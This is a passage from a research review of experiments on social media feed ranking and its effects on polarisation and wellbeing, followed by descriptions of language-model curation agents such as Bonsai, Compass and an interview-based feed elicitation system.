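There are reasons to wait for a replication before relying on this result. The estimated harm is two and a half times the benefit of leaving Facebook, which is a lot for hiding about one post in thirteen. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.25, so the true effect could be much smaller. The main analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout did not differ between the groups. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a much larger experiment, found no effect on wellbeing across its five versions combined, one of which pushed toxic posts down the feed. Both results may be right, because pushing a post down is milder than hiding it.

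*The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of more distress and less loneliness on Bluesky, a social network where users can choose among many feeds. The study matched 81,345 people who had engaged with a News feed with 83,711 similar people who had not. The news readers' later posts contained more language typical of depression, stress and anxiety, but less language typical of loneliness. This was not a randomised experiment, and people who seek out news may differ in ways that matching misses. The software that classified the language was also trained on Reddit's mental health forums, and it might mistake words about grim news for signs of distress. People opt into the News feed, and it lists the newest headlines first, so any distress it causes is not due to engagement ranking.

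### Switching the algorithm off at Meta

Most of the political experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Affective polarisation differs from disagreement about policy, since a person can hold extreme views on taxation and still like people who disagree.

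In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested whether ranking affected this gap, in the same Meta experiment that measured the fall in time spent. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton University's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers moved some users to a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

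*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook users with the chronological feed saw almost half as much uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, a rise that Cunningham and colleagues also describe. After three months, however, the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, positions on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

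In a related experiment from the same collaboration, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. People saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but none of the eight political attitudes measured changed measurably. Another team in the collaboration removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also found no effect on polarisation.

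Some readers are suspicious of this work because Meta took part in it. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to observe the collaboration, said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Iyer also quotes Wagner calling the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Wagner's criticism concerns which questions the researchers could ask, and gives no reason to think the answers are wrong.

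Those questions were fairly narrow. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that a chronological feed is an odd baseline, partly because people like its posts less. If a feed halves incivility but adds dubious news, the two effects might cancel out. The participants' friends also still had the ordinary algorithm, which shaped the posts they wrote and shared. Milli and colleagues add that such an experiment can't detect whether people learn from ranking to write provocative posts, because the writers carry on as before.

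### Switching it on at X

Guess and colleagues could only test switching the algorithm off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without involving X, and asked which feed they already used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

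About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed. Moving some of these users to the chronological feed switched the algorithm off, as in the Meta experiment. Moving some chronological-feed users to "For you" switched it on. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
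| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

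Of the people who moved to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological one. Those who moved were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

Switching people off the algorithmic feed did not shift their opinions back. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, since the group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other and its estimated effects were close to zero.

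The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the posts some participants would see under each setting. The algorithmic feed showed 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feed would then show these people a share of posts by conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than it would show people who had never switched. Turning off the ranking removes its recommendations, but users still follow the accounts they followed because of them.

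Only about 1,200 participants had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and the researchers switched the algorithm on for about half of them. These 1,200 were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but this group may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish to control what they read, which could have affected how they responded to the algorithm. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, because Democrats' views hardly changed.

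Whether the shift counts as harm depends partly on one's politics. Someone who came to care more about inflation might say they had learned something. A less partisan complaint is that these users had not asked for a more conservative feed, and switching back to their old setting would not have fully restored their old feed.

The experiment didn't detect any harm to wellbeing from first exposure to the algorithm, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Based on the published p-values, switching the algorithm on could have reduced wellbeing by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The estimate for switching it off is more precise, and allows an improvement of about 0.03 standard deviations at most, or half the benefit of leaving Facebook.

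### Why the Meta and X results differ

Much of the disagreement between the two experiments disappears when we compare like with like. Neither found any change in affective polarisation, and neither found political effects from switching an algorithm off. The new result comes from switching it on, which the Meta team did not test.

The explanation based on followed accounts fits this pattern well. Almost everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed for years and would have kept the pages and groups they found through it. Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments in which people left Facebook entirely, and so stopped seeing those accounts too, did find political effects. Leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation, and leaving in 2020 appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the second result missed its preregistered threshold. Direct evidence from Facebook would be hard to get because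 so few users don't already have the algorithm switched on.

The two platforms also carry very different amounts of politics. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, while Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of 6% for content viewed on Facebook in 2020. The definitions aren't identical, but the gap is large. Reordering a feed that contains little politics gives political content little chance to affect users, which probably explains part of the difference in results. It doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off on X, where political posts are common, also had no effect.

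The outcomes that changed on X were opinions about current events, such as the war in Ukraine. People probably hold these less firmly than their feelings about the two parties, which have formed over decades. The two re-ranking experiments both changed feelings towards the other party during the 2024 presidential campaign, which makes it harder to accept another suggestion, that attitudes are too fixed to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

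### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once, so useful and harmful changes can offset each other. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of one kind of post.

The researchers focused on posts that express contempt for the other party or for democracy. Earlier research had listed eight such attitudes, including support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and a wish to keep one's distance from the other side. When a participant opened X, a browser extension sent the feed to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of the eight attitudes each one expressed. Posts with four or more counted as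 hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order, about three seconds after the participant opened it.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed, in which about a tenth of posts were hostile. Over the next week, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feed, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. The other experiment added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised its treated group's exposure by 23%.

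People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error that only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming). Either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments changed the number of hostile posts in opposite directions and found opposite effects of about the same size. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

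Emotions also changed, but briefly. In short in-feed surveys, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Extra hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. In later surveys about the whole week, the differences were no longer significant. These results fit the Twitter audit, in which engagement ranking made readers angrier as they read. They also make the Warwick result less puzzling, since a filter could reduce people's momentary irritation and still leave them lonelier by the end of the month.

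The study only partly supports the case against engagement ranking. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly in either experiment. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues infer that ranking for engagement probably spreads hostility anyway, because it favours political posts and a third of those were hostile. If so, hostility is a by-product, and a platform could reduce it without losing much engagement. However, the experiments lasted only a week and the final survey came a day after they ended, so the study can't show how long the warmer feelings lasted.

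### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran the longest and broadest test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They invited researchers to submit alternative ranking algorithms, had a panel judge the entries, and tested three of the entries alongside two algorithms of their own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample was 9,386 people, some of whom kept the platforms' normal ranking.

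Several of the rankers use bridging, which means favouring posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide or help them understand each other. While an engagement ranker predicts whether a user will respond to a post, a bridging ranker might predict whether Democrats and Republicans would both value it, and so rank a post low if it delights one side by insulting the other. All five rankers used language-model classifiers to identify the posts to favour.

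| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | Lower, but not significantly |
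| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Lower, but not significantly |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's topics from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Averaged over the five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which the paper's abstract rounds to 0.03. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by 1.5 points. The experiment was too small to show which ranker worked best, but all five were estimated to reduce polarisation, which makes a chance result less likely.

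Stray and colleagues note that the gap between American partisans has been widening by about 0.6 points a year, so the rankers reversed roughly two and a half years of it. This is correct, but it sounds impressive mainly because the yearly rise is so small. They also compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi's 2.1, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues reported only warmth towards the other party. In Stray's larger experiment, part of the change came from people cooling towards their own side, so their warmth towards the other side must have risen by less than 1.5 points.

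The rankers changed the time people spent on each site by only seconds a day. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* states that the reason X differed is unknown. The rise suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising the time people spent there.

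These results bear on lsusr's argument that the platforms have too great a conflict of interest to change their feeds. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one cut users' time on Facebook by a fifth, while adjusting part of the ranking cut it by about 22 seconds a day per user on desktop computers. Facebook might still object to the smaller loss, but making the feed somewhat better seems to reduce use much less than the Meta experiment implied.

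Users reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, with their answers to four questions declining by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), while the ranker that moved toxic posts down caused no significant drop. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the inserted posts may have displaced posts from accounts people followed. They also say they had no real chance to test the rankers on users beforehand, and an ordinary product team might have fixed some of these problems.

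The rankers had no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Two features of the experiment could make its estimates too low. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. It also changed only what readers saw, whereas a platform that adopted a bridging ranker would give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. The team expect larger effects in that case, which is plausible but untested. Only 3,739 people, a minority of the sample, answered the last survey, which weakens the evidence about the final months, although dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

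### Researchers' goals and users' goals

None of these re-ranking and filtering experiments began by asking participants what they wanted to see. Piccardi and colleagues took their target from a list of threats to democracy, a panel of academics helped choose the Challenge's rankers, and the Warwick team set a toxicity threshold. The Warwick study's recruitment advertisements offered a paid chance to improve one's social media experience and did not mention the filter. The experiments show that outside software can reorder a live feed within seconds, and can do so for months with measurable results. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if each user set the software's goals.

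The two kinds of goal can conflict, as they apparently did with Add News, which had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but also the largest drop in users' experience. A curation agent that followed declared preferences might well have removed the extra news within a week, which could have undone the fall in polarisation. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences likewise kept attacks on users' opponents. Advocates of curation agents can't assume that the agents would bring the benefits of bridging, because many users will not ask for it.

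The harm in the Warwick study wouldn't necessarily occur with curation agents either, because its participants could not see what the filter had removed or make an exception for a friend. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or treat posts by friends more leniently than posts by influencers. A user could give a curation agent either rule in a sentence, for example "hide insults from strangers, but leave my family alone".

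## How a curation agent builds a feed

To apply a rule such as "hide insults from strangers, but leave my family alone", software has to turn it into places to look for posts, a test for each post and a way of ordering the posts that pass. Bonsai, a research system from Princeton University and EPFL in Lausanne, does this in four stages that the user can inspect and edit. El Malki and colleagues built it for Bluesky, which runs on the AT Protocol, an open protocol that lets outsiders read public posts and supply feeds.

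Bluesky already had custom feeds, which a user or third party defines and the app displays, but the usual tools for building them rely on rules. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of people who make such feeds, describes a news feed with more than 10,000 likes that runs on keywords and lists of accounts. Keywords can't easily separate posts about making video games from posts about playing them, the sort of distinction one Bonsai user wanted.

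### From a request to a pool of posts

Suppose a user types "research and field reports about rivers and floods, no party politics". In the planning stage, a language model (GPT-4o in the version tested) turns this request into five to eight single-word search terms, such as "rivers", "floods" and "hydrology". Bonsai searches for those words in the titles and descriptions of 1,277 custom feeds, 300 lists and 205 starter packs (sets of accounts that someone has put together for others to follow). The model also drafts preferences, such as "include posts about flood research" and "limit posts about party politics".

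Planning ends with a draft that the user can change. They can add or remove sources, rewrite the preferences, and mark each one "strongly prefer", "prefer", "show less often" or "never show".

Bonsai's sourcing stage then collects posts from these sources. For a new feed, it takes up to 100 posts per source from the previous 96 hours, then checks for new ones every 30 minutes. No model judges quality at this stage, but sourcing still limits the whole feed because later stages can only discard and reorder the posts it collects.

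### Scoring and ordering the posts

In the curating stage, GPT-4o compares each post, including any images, with the user's preferences and scores its relevance from 0 to 10. A post gets 8 to 10 if it fits something the user strongly prefers, 5 to 7 if it fits something they prefer, 3 or 4 if no preference covers it, and 1 or 2 if it fits something they want less often. A post that fits something marked "never show" gets 0, and Bonsai drops it.

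The scoring prompt also includes a preference the user didn't write, which is to let neutral posts through by default for variety. A feed about rivers will therefore carry some posts about other things. Many people would probably choose that default, but they might like to know about it.

The scored posts enter the ranking stage, which returns the finished feed. Bonsai sorts them three times: by relevance, by recency and by popularity. It calculates popularity as:

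popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

Unlike X's formula, which predicts what the user will do, this measures what other people have already done, and the user decides how much weight it gets.

Bonsai merges the three lists with a weighted Borda count, a method that combines rankings using only each item's position. The top post in a list has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. Bonsai multiplies each rank by a weight, adds the results, and puts the post with the lowest total first:

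total = (relevance weight × relevance rank) + (recency weight × recency rank) + (popularity weight × popularity rank)

The weights add up to 1. Users set them by choosing one of four presets: "Focused" favours relevance, "Fresh" favours recency, "Trending" favours popularity and "Balanced" weights all three equally. The posts and weights below are invented. The hydrologist's thread has 30 likes, 5 reposts and 5 replies, so its popularity is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55.

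| Post | Relevance score (rank) | Age (rank) | Popularity (rank) | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist's thread on flood maps | 9 (1) | 20 hours (3) | 55 (2) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Newspaper report on a dam | 7 (2) | 8 hours (2) | 790 (1) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Photograph of a river this morning | 5 (3) | 1 hour (1) | 24 (3) | 2.6 | 1.6 |

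The weights are for relevance, recency and popularity, in that order. The hydrologist comes first and the photograph last when relevance matters most, and the order reverses when recency does.

The newspaper report is over fourteen times as popular as the hydrologist's thread but ranks only one place above it in the popularity list. Using ranks therefore stops a viral post from outweighing everything else, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores. It also handles ties badly. Hundreds of posts share ten possible relevance scores, yet the published pseudocode gives each post its own rank and has no rule for breaking ties. If sixty posts score 8, two of them could end up fifty places apart by accident.

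### How well Bonsai worked

To check the feeds, El Malki and colleagues picked 14 at random and asked seven annotators each to compare 60 posts with the preferences the feeds' owners had written. The annotators rated 70% of the posts relevant or better, including 26% perfectly relevant. They rated 16% not relevant and thought 7% should have been excluded. An eighth annotator rated some of the same posts, and those ratings agreed well with the original ratings.

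Some of the irrelevant posts may have come from the instruction to let neutral posts through, which would make them more a design choice than a mistake. The 7% is harder to excuse, because in a batch of 35 posts, the number X loads at once, it would mean two or three that the user had asked not to see. The 70% is hard to judge because nobody rated a keyword feed or Bluesky's own feed in the same way for comparison.

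In the summer of 2025, 15 Bluesky users took part in the field study for a median of 11 days, with interviews at the start and end. They built 36 feeds, of which 20 combined several topics and 15 included an instruction to remove or reduce something. Several participants found writers and newspapers they wouldn't otherwise have seen. One could finally read colleagues' research posts without their political ones, which isn't possible by following or muting an account. Others were relieved that likes no longer trained the feed, so they could like a friend's post out of politeness. A participant with long experience of rule-based tools said Bonsai produced in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours.

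Maintaining a feed took more work than starting one. Four participants put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes after the first version because it was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either stopped using Bonsai or built a different feed. One had asked for posts by people nearby, but Bonsai had no location data and suggested other things without making that clear. Another went back to the ordinary "Following" feed after finding that the best posts came from accounts they already followed. Participants also struggled to tell which source a post had come from, so they didn't know what to change when a feed went wrong.

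This is decent evidence that such a system can work for people who want one, but it is a small study of an unusual group. All but one of the participants were academics, and five already used custom feeds. El Malki and colleagues don't claim that the findings generalise. They note that Bluesky has less content and weaker engagement-based feeds than its larger rivals, so a participant who preferred Bonsai to Bluesky's recommendations might not have preferred it to TikTok's. The study had no comparison group, and eleven days is too short to show whether people would keep maintaining their feeds once the novelty had worn off.

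### Comparing blog posts two at a time

Bonsai has a model score each post on its own, which suits short social posts that arrive by the hundred and stop being interesting within a day or two. A slower method may choose better for essays and blogs. *Scaling Curation with LLM Comparisons*, a blog post last updated in August 2026, describes a system that searches the web and repeatedly asks a language model which of two articles a given reader would find more interesting. Its example request is for programming articles unrelated to AI, by people who build compilers and operating systems the hard way.

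A language model first writes three to five search queries from the description. It then splits each query the same way, stopping when it judges a query specific enough to run. For example, it might split "compilers from scratch" into narrower queries such as "parsing from scratch", but leave "hobby OS projects" as it is. Three rounds produce 50 to 100 searches.

Search results contain a lot of rubbish, so a model next scores every page from 0 to 1 for relevance, and the system keeps anything above 0.2. In the author's example, an article on debugging at the payments company Stripe scores 0.6 and a list of coding bootcamps scores 0.05. The cut-off is deliberately low because the system leaves finer judgements to the comparisons.

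The system keeps its articles in a search tree, a structure that halves the remaining possibilities at each step, because comparing every article with every other would take far too many calls to the model. It first compares a new article with one near the middle of the ranking, then with one from the better or worse half, depending on the result, and continues until it finds the article's place. This takes about eight comparisons for 200 articles when the tree is well balanced. Once the list passes a maximum size, such as 200, the system removes the lowest-ranked article. The reader can vote articles up or down, and the system includes those votes in later comparisons as examples of the reader's taste.

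This avoids the many tied scores that Bonsai's scale allows. However, an article that loses an early comparison by mistake goes into the wrong half and may stay there. The model could also choose inconsistently, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The post includes no measurements of how good the resulting lists are, and its author works on the service it recommends for running large batches of model calls. The method still fits blogs well, because a good essay will be just as good next week and readers won't mind if the ranking takes several minutes.

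### Cheap filters and trained scorers

Asking a large model to read every candidate is slow and costs money per item, so many systems use embeddings to narrow the field first. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. X's Phoenix also compares embeddings, starting from the user's behaviour, but a curation agent can start from a written description of an interest. *Scour*, a developer's update on a service that matches new posts to each user's interests, reports around 1.6 billion comparisons a second.

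At that speed, an embedding search can cut a million articles to a few hundred, which a language model can then read properly. But the search is crude. The request "programming, but not AI" mentions AI, so its embedding may be close to those of articles about AI. Embeddings are also better at matching subjects than at distinguishing careful articles from careless ones. El Malki and colleagues suggest a similar division of work for any large version of Bonsai, with language models helping users set their goals and cheaper models doing most of the ranking.

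The scoring model can learn from a user's ratings instead of following written instructions. *Building a Personalized News Reader with AI* (2024 or earlier) describes a reader whose developer decided against having a language model rate articles because people's preferences are so hard to explain precisely. The developer instead trained a smaller model on their own ratings and used a language model only for summaries and topics. *RSS Swipr* (Dubach, 2026) describes a blog reader that learns from left and right swipes. Given an article the user liked and one they didn't, its model ranks the liked one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One in five of the articles it shows is chosen at random, in case the user's taste is wider than the model predicts.

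Trained scorers can learn tastes that users can't put into words, but they need many ratings before they're useful and can't immediately follow an instruction like "nothing about the election until Friday". The two methods are easy to combine, since a written rule can exclude items and a trained scorer can rank the rest.

### Re-ranking a platform's recommendations

An agent often can't search the whole catalogue of a shop or large social platform, but it can reorder whatever the platform offers. *InstructAgent* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind, first known as iAgent. One model works out what the user's instruction implies and looks things up if necessary. Another reorders the platform's list, and a check confirms that the new list contains the same items, since language models sometimes drop or invent items. A more advanced version keeps a profile of the user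 based only on that user's feedback. In tests on books, films and local businesses, this version beat the best existing method by an average of 16.6%.

These tests were fairly easy for the agent. Each list contained one item the user had chosen and nine random ones. A language model wrote the instruction from the user's review of the chosen item, although the researchers removed instructions that made the answer too obvious. For one test they planted advertisements from another domain, such as a film in a list of books, which were much easier to spot than anything a real advertiser would choose.

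*Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. Its simulated platform ranks 50 items well, using patterns across many customers that the agent can't see. The agent sees the ranking and the user's history on other services, then chooses a final ten. The study counts a rescue when the agent includes an item that the user went on to choose but the platform had missed, and a harmful override when the agent removes an item that the user went on to choose and the platform had included. The agent improves on the platform only if rescues outnumber harmful overrides.

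One test used the real histories of 645 people who played games on Steam and on Nintendo or Xbox consoles. The agent had to help Steam's simulated recommender find the next game each person took up.

| Who chose the final ten | Rescues | Harmful overrides | Right game in the final ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform alone | – | – | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 8.5% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 12.2% | 40.8% |
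| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 9.0% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after training for this task | 13.2% | 6.0% | 47.9% |

The small model did harm until the researchers trained it for the task. It then did better than the much larger Opus, making about as many rescues but fewer harmful overrides. Knowing when to leave the platform's choice alone therefore seems to be a skill that models can learn separately from general ability.

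Both studies define success as predicting what the user went on to choose, which is a revealed preference. If someone asks for fewer shooting games and then buys one, an agent that followed the request would be scored as having made a harmful override. The results show that an agent loses useful information if it ignores the platform's ranking, but not how well an agent serves people who want to choose differently.

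A re-ranking agent also can't offer anything the platform left out of its original list. The agent in *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) avoids this limit by following the platform's own links. Most shops and video sites show related items on each item's page. The agent picks an item from the first list that is likely to lead to useful ones, opens its page in the background and collects the related items. After eight such steps, it chooses ten items from everything it has collected.

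In one test, the user wanted equal numbers of films from before and after 1990. The simulated platform never managed this, because each film led to others from the same period, and reordering its ten suggestions couldn't change the mix. Sato's agent succeeded 68% of the time. When shoppers wanted an even split of cheap and expensive household goods, the agent raised the success rate from 16% to 64%. These tests used stored data and checked only whether the final ten had the requested mix, not whether people would have liked the films. But the method needs nothing from the platform beyond the pages it already shows, and it could suit YouTube, where every video comes with suggestions for the next.

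### Steering a video feed

Short video is the hardest case. A model can read a social post in a moment, but watching or transcribing a video takes longer than the few seconds a viewer may spend on it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a partial solution for YouTube Shorts, which loads its next few videos in advance. A browser extension intercepts that queue and collects each video's title, description and three thumbnails. A model turns these into a short summary, and the extension compares the summary's embedding with those of the user's written preferences. This method may well miss anything that appears only in the speech or in frames between the thumbnails.

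The Compass extension removes videos that match something the user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of videos from the past 48 hours match something they want to see more of, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them. These false signals of the user's behaviour are meant to make YouTube's engagement-optimised recommender offer more such videos. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts videos directly into the feed.

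Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days. Eight used the full system, which kept steering the feed by itself and occasionally asked questions while they browsed. The other seven used a version that steered the feed only when they set a preference or pressed a button. Both groups could state preferences, but 49% of the videos shown to the full-system group matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% for the other group. Such videos made up 59% of the full-system group's watch time, compared with 21%. One person in the comparison group forgot that the software was there. The study was as small as Bonsai's, and its participants came through the researchers' personal contacts, but it suggests that an agent can take over much of the upkeep that Bonsai's users found tiresome.

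Any design that works through a browser extension also has to persuade people to keep the extension installed. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

### Finding writers the reader doesn't know

The simplest curation agent would filter a reader's existing subscriptions. This is safe because the reader has already vetted every source. It adds little for someone who follows twenty blogs and could skim the headlines themselves, and more for someone who follows five hundred, but it doesn't find new sources for either of them. Lazar and colleagues likewise object that subscription-only feeds leave all the work of discovery to the user.

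An agent can instead search the open web, as the pairwise system does, but then it has to judge sources that neither it nor the reader knows. A page from an unfamiliar blog may have nothing like the likes and reposts which show that somebody on a social network thought a post worth sharing. A model can tell whether the page is relevant and clearly written, but it has much less evidence of whether the author knows the subject. Some authors also write pages specifically to fool the model.

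Bonsai avoids much of this problem by relying on other people's choices. Its database holds only feeds that had at least two likes, and a starter pack is somebody's recommendation. Dubach's blog reader can likewise start from curated lists of blogs. These shortcuts are sensible but can miss a good writer who isn't on anybody's list. Bonsai can also find individual posts by keyword, but only if the author used the right words.

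Some newer agents draw on a wider range of material. *ClawRec* (2026) describes one that works out what a user needs from their activity across several services, then recommends material from different kinds of sources. It outperformed the alternatives in tests with simulated users. Platforms can also build conversational feeds. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system in which users say what they want and a language model adjusts the ranking, but it selects only from the platform's own posts.

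The tests of Bonsai can't show how serious the discovery problem is, because annotators rated the posts that reached the feed and nobody counted the good ones that didn't. A feed of ten excellent posts about rivers could score 100% while missing the best fifty. To measure what an agent misses, people would have to search widely for good posts themselves and then check how many the agent had found. This would take a lot of work, but it matters most for a startup that curates blogs, because readers can easily tell when an article bores them but have no way to notice one they never saw.

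## Turning what users want into instructions

Most curation agents start from a written request, and first requests leave a lot out, such as whether "funny posts" can include sarcasm or news can include opinion. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap, meaning that people want custom feeds but don't foresee the choices that determine whether a feed is any good. They consider it a major reason why custom feeds aren't more common, and it may explain some of the disappointment with first feeds in the Bonsai field study.

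Psychologists have described two habits that would produce such a gap. People believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and when they plan, they picture the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. Librarians deal with the same difficulty in the reference interview by treating a reader's first question as provisional and asking about the need behind it. Popowski and colleagues automated this interview for people who want a feed of Bluesky posts.

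### An interview before the feed

The user first writes a short description of the feed. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then asks about it one question at a time, in three stages:

1. Purpose: what the user wants from the feed, and how they want to feel while reading it.
2. Topics: which neighbouring subjects to include, which to leave out, and whether some matter more than others.
3. Qualities: what tone, framing and level of detail suit the user, and what would spoil a post on the right subject.

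After each answer, the user marks the preference as essential, preferred or mildly preferred. The model aims for two or three questions per stage and is instructed to make clear that "no preference" is an acceptable answer. At the end, the user can add or correct anything, and the model turns the conversation into a detailed specification.

One participant asked for unbiased news. The table paraphrases the original request and the specification that came out of the interview.

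| | Participant's own description | Specification after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | News | American news, plus major foreign events that clearly affect the United States |
| Sources | Reliable and well sourced, with nothing fake or misrepresented | A link to a reputable source where one exists; a score of zero for rumours presented as fact |
| Opinion | Unbiased | A score of zero for pure opinion; a penalty for partisan framing, even with a link |
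| Length and detail | Not mentioned | A few sentences with brief background and one or two key facts; a penalty for jargon and long runs of statistics |
| Tone | Not mentioned | Calm; a penalty for alarmist wording, capital letters and too many emojis |

Sometimes a single question improved the feed. Another participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. The participant said northeast Ohio, and later praised the new feed for its local focus and for having fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

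The system then judges posts in two passes. In the first, the model compares each post with a broad description of relevant subjects and discards those that don't fit. In the second, it scores the remaining posts from 0 to 1 against the full specification. The passes are separate because when Popowski and colleagues tried making both judgements at once, posts on subjects the user had ruled out scored well by meeting the other criteria. For example, a calm, well-sourced report on a football match might score well in a feed whose owner didn't want sport.

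### How much the interview helped

Popowski and colleagues tested the method on 400 Americans from two online crowdsourcing sites. Everyone first described a feed in their own words, with little guidance. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to make a second version, either by taking the interview or by writing a new description after reading advice. The advice covered the same points as the interview, including the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The group given advice shows whether people can close the gap themselves once they know what to think about.

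The system built two feeds for each participant from a fixed collection of 20,000 Bluesky posts and showed them side by side in random order. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed, then said which feed they preferred.

| How the participant made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | Neutral | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
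| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who were interviewed showed a significant preference for the new feed, but those given only written advice did not. Many in the advice group changed their descriptions so little that they could hardly tell their two feeds apart. The difference between the groups was significant but modest, and nobody directly compared an interview feed with one based on written advice.

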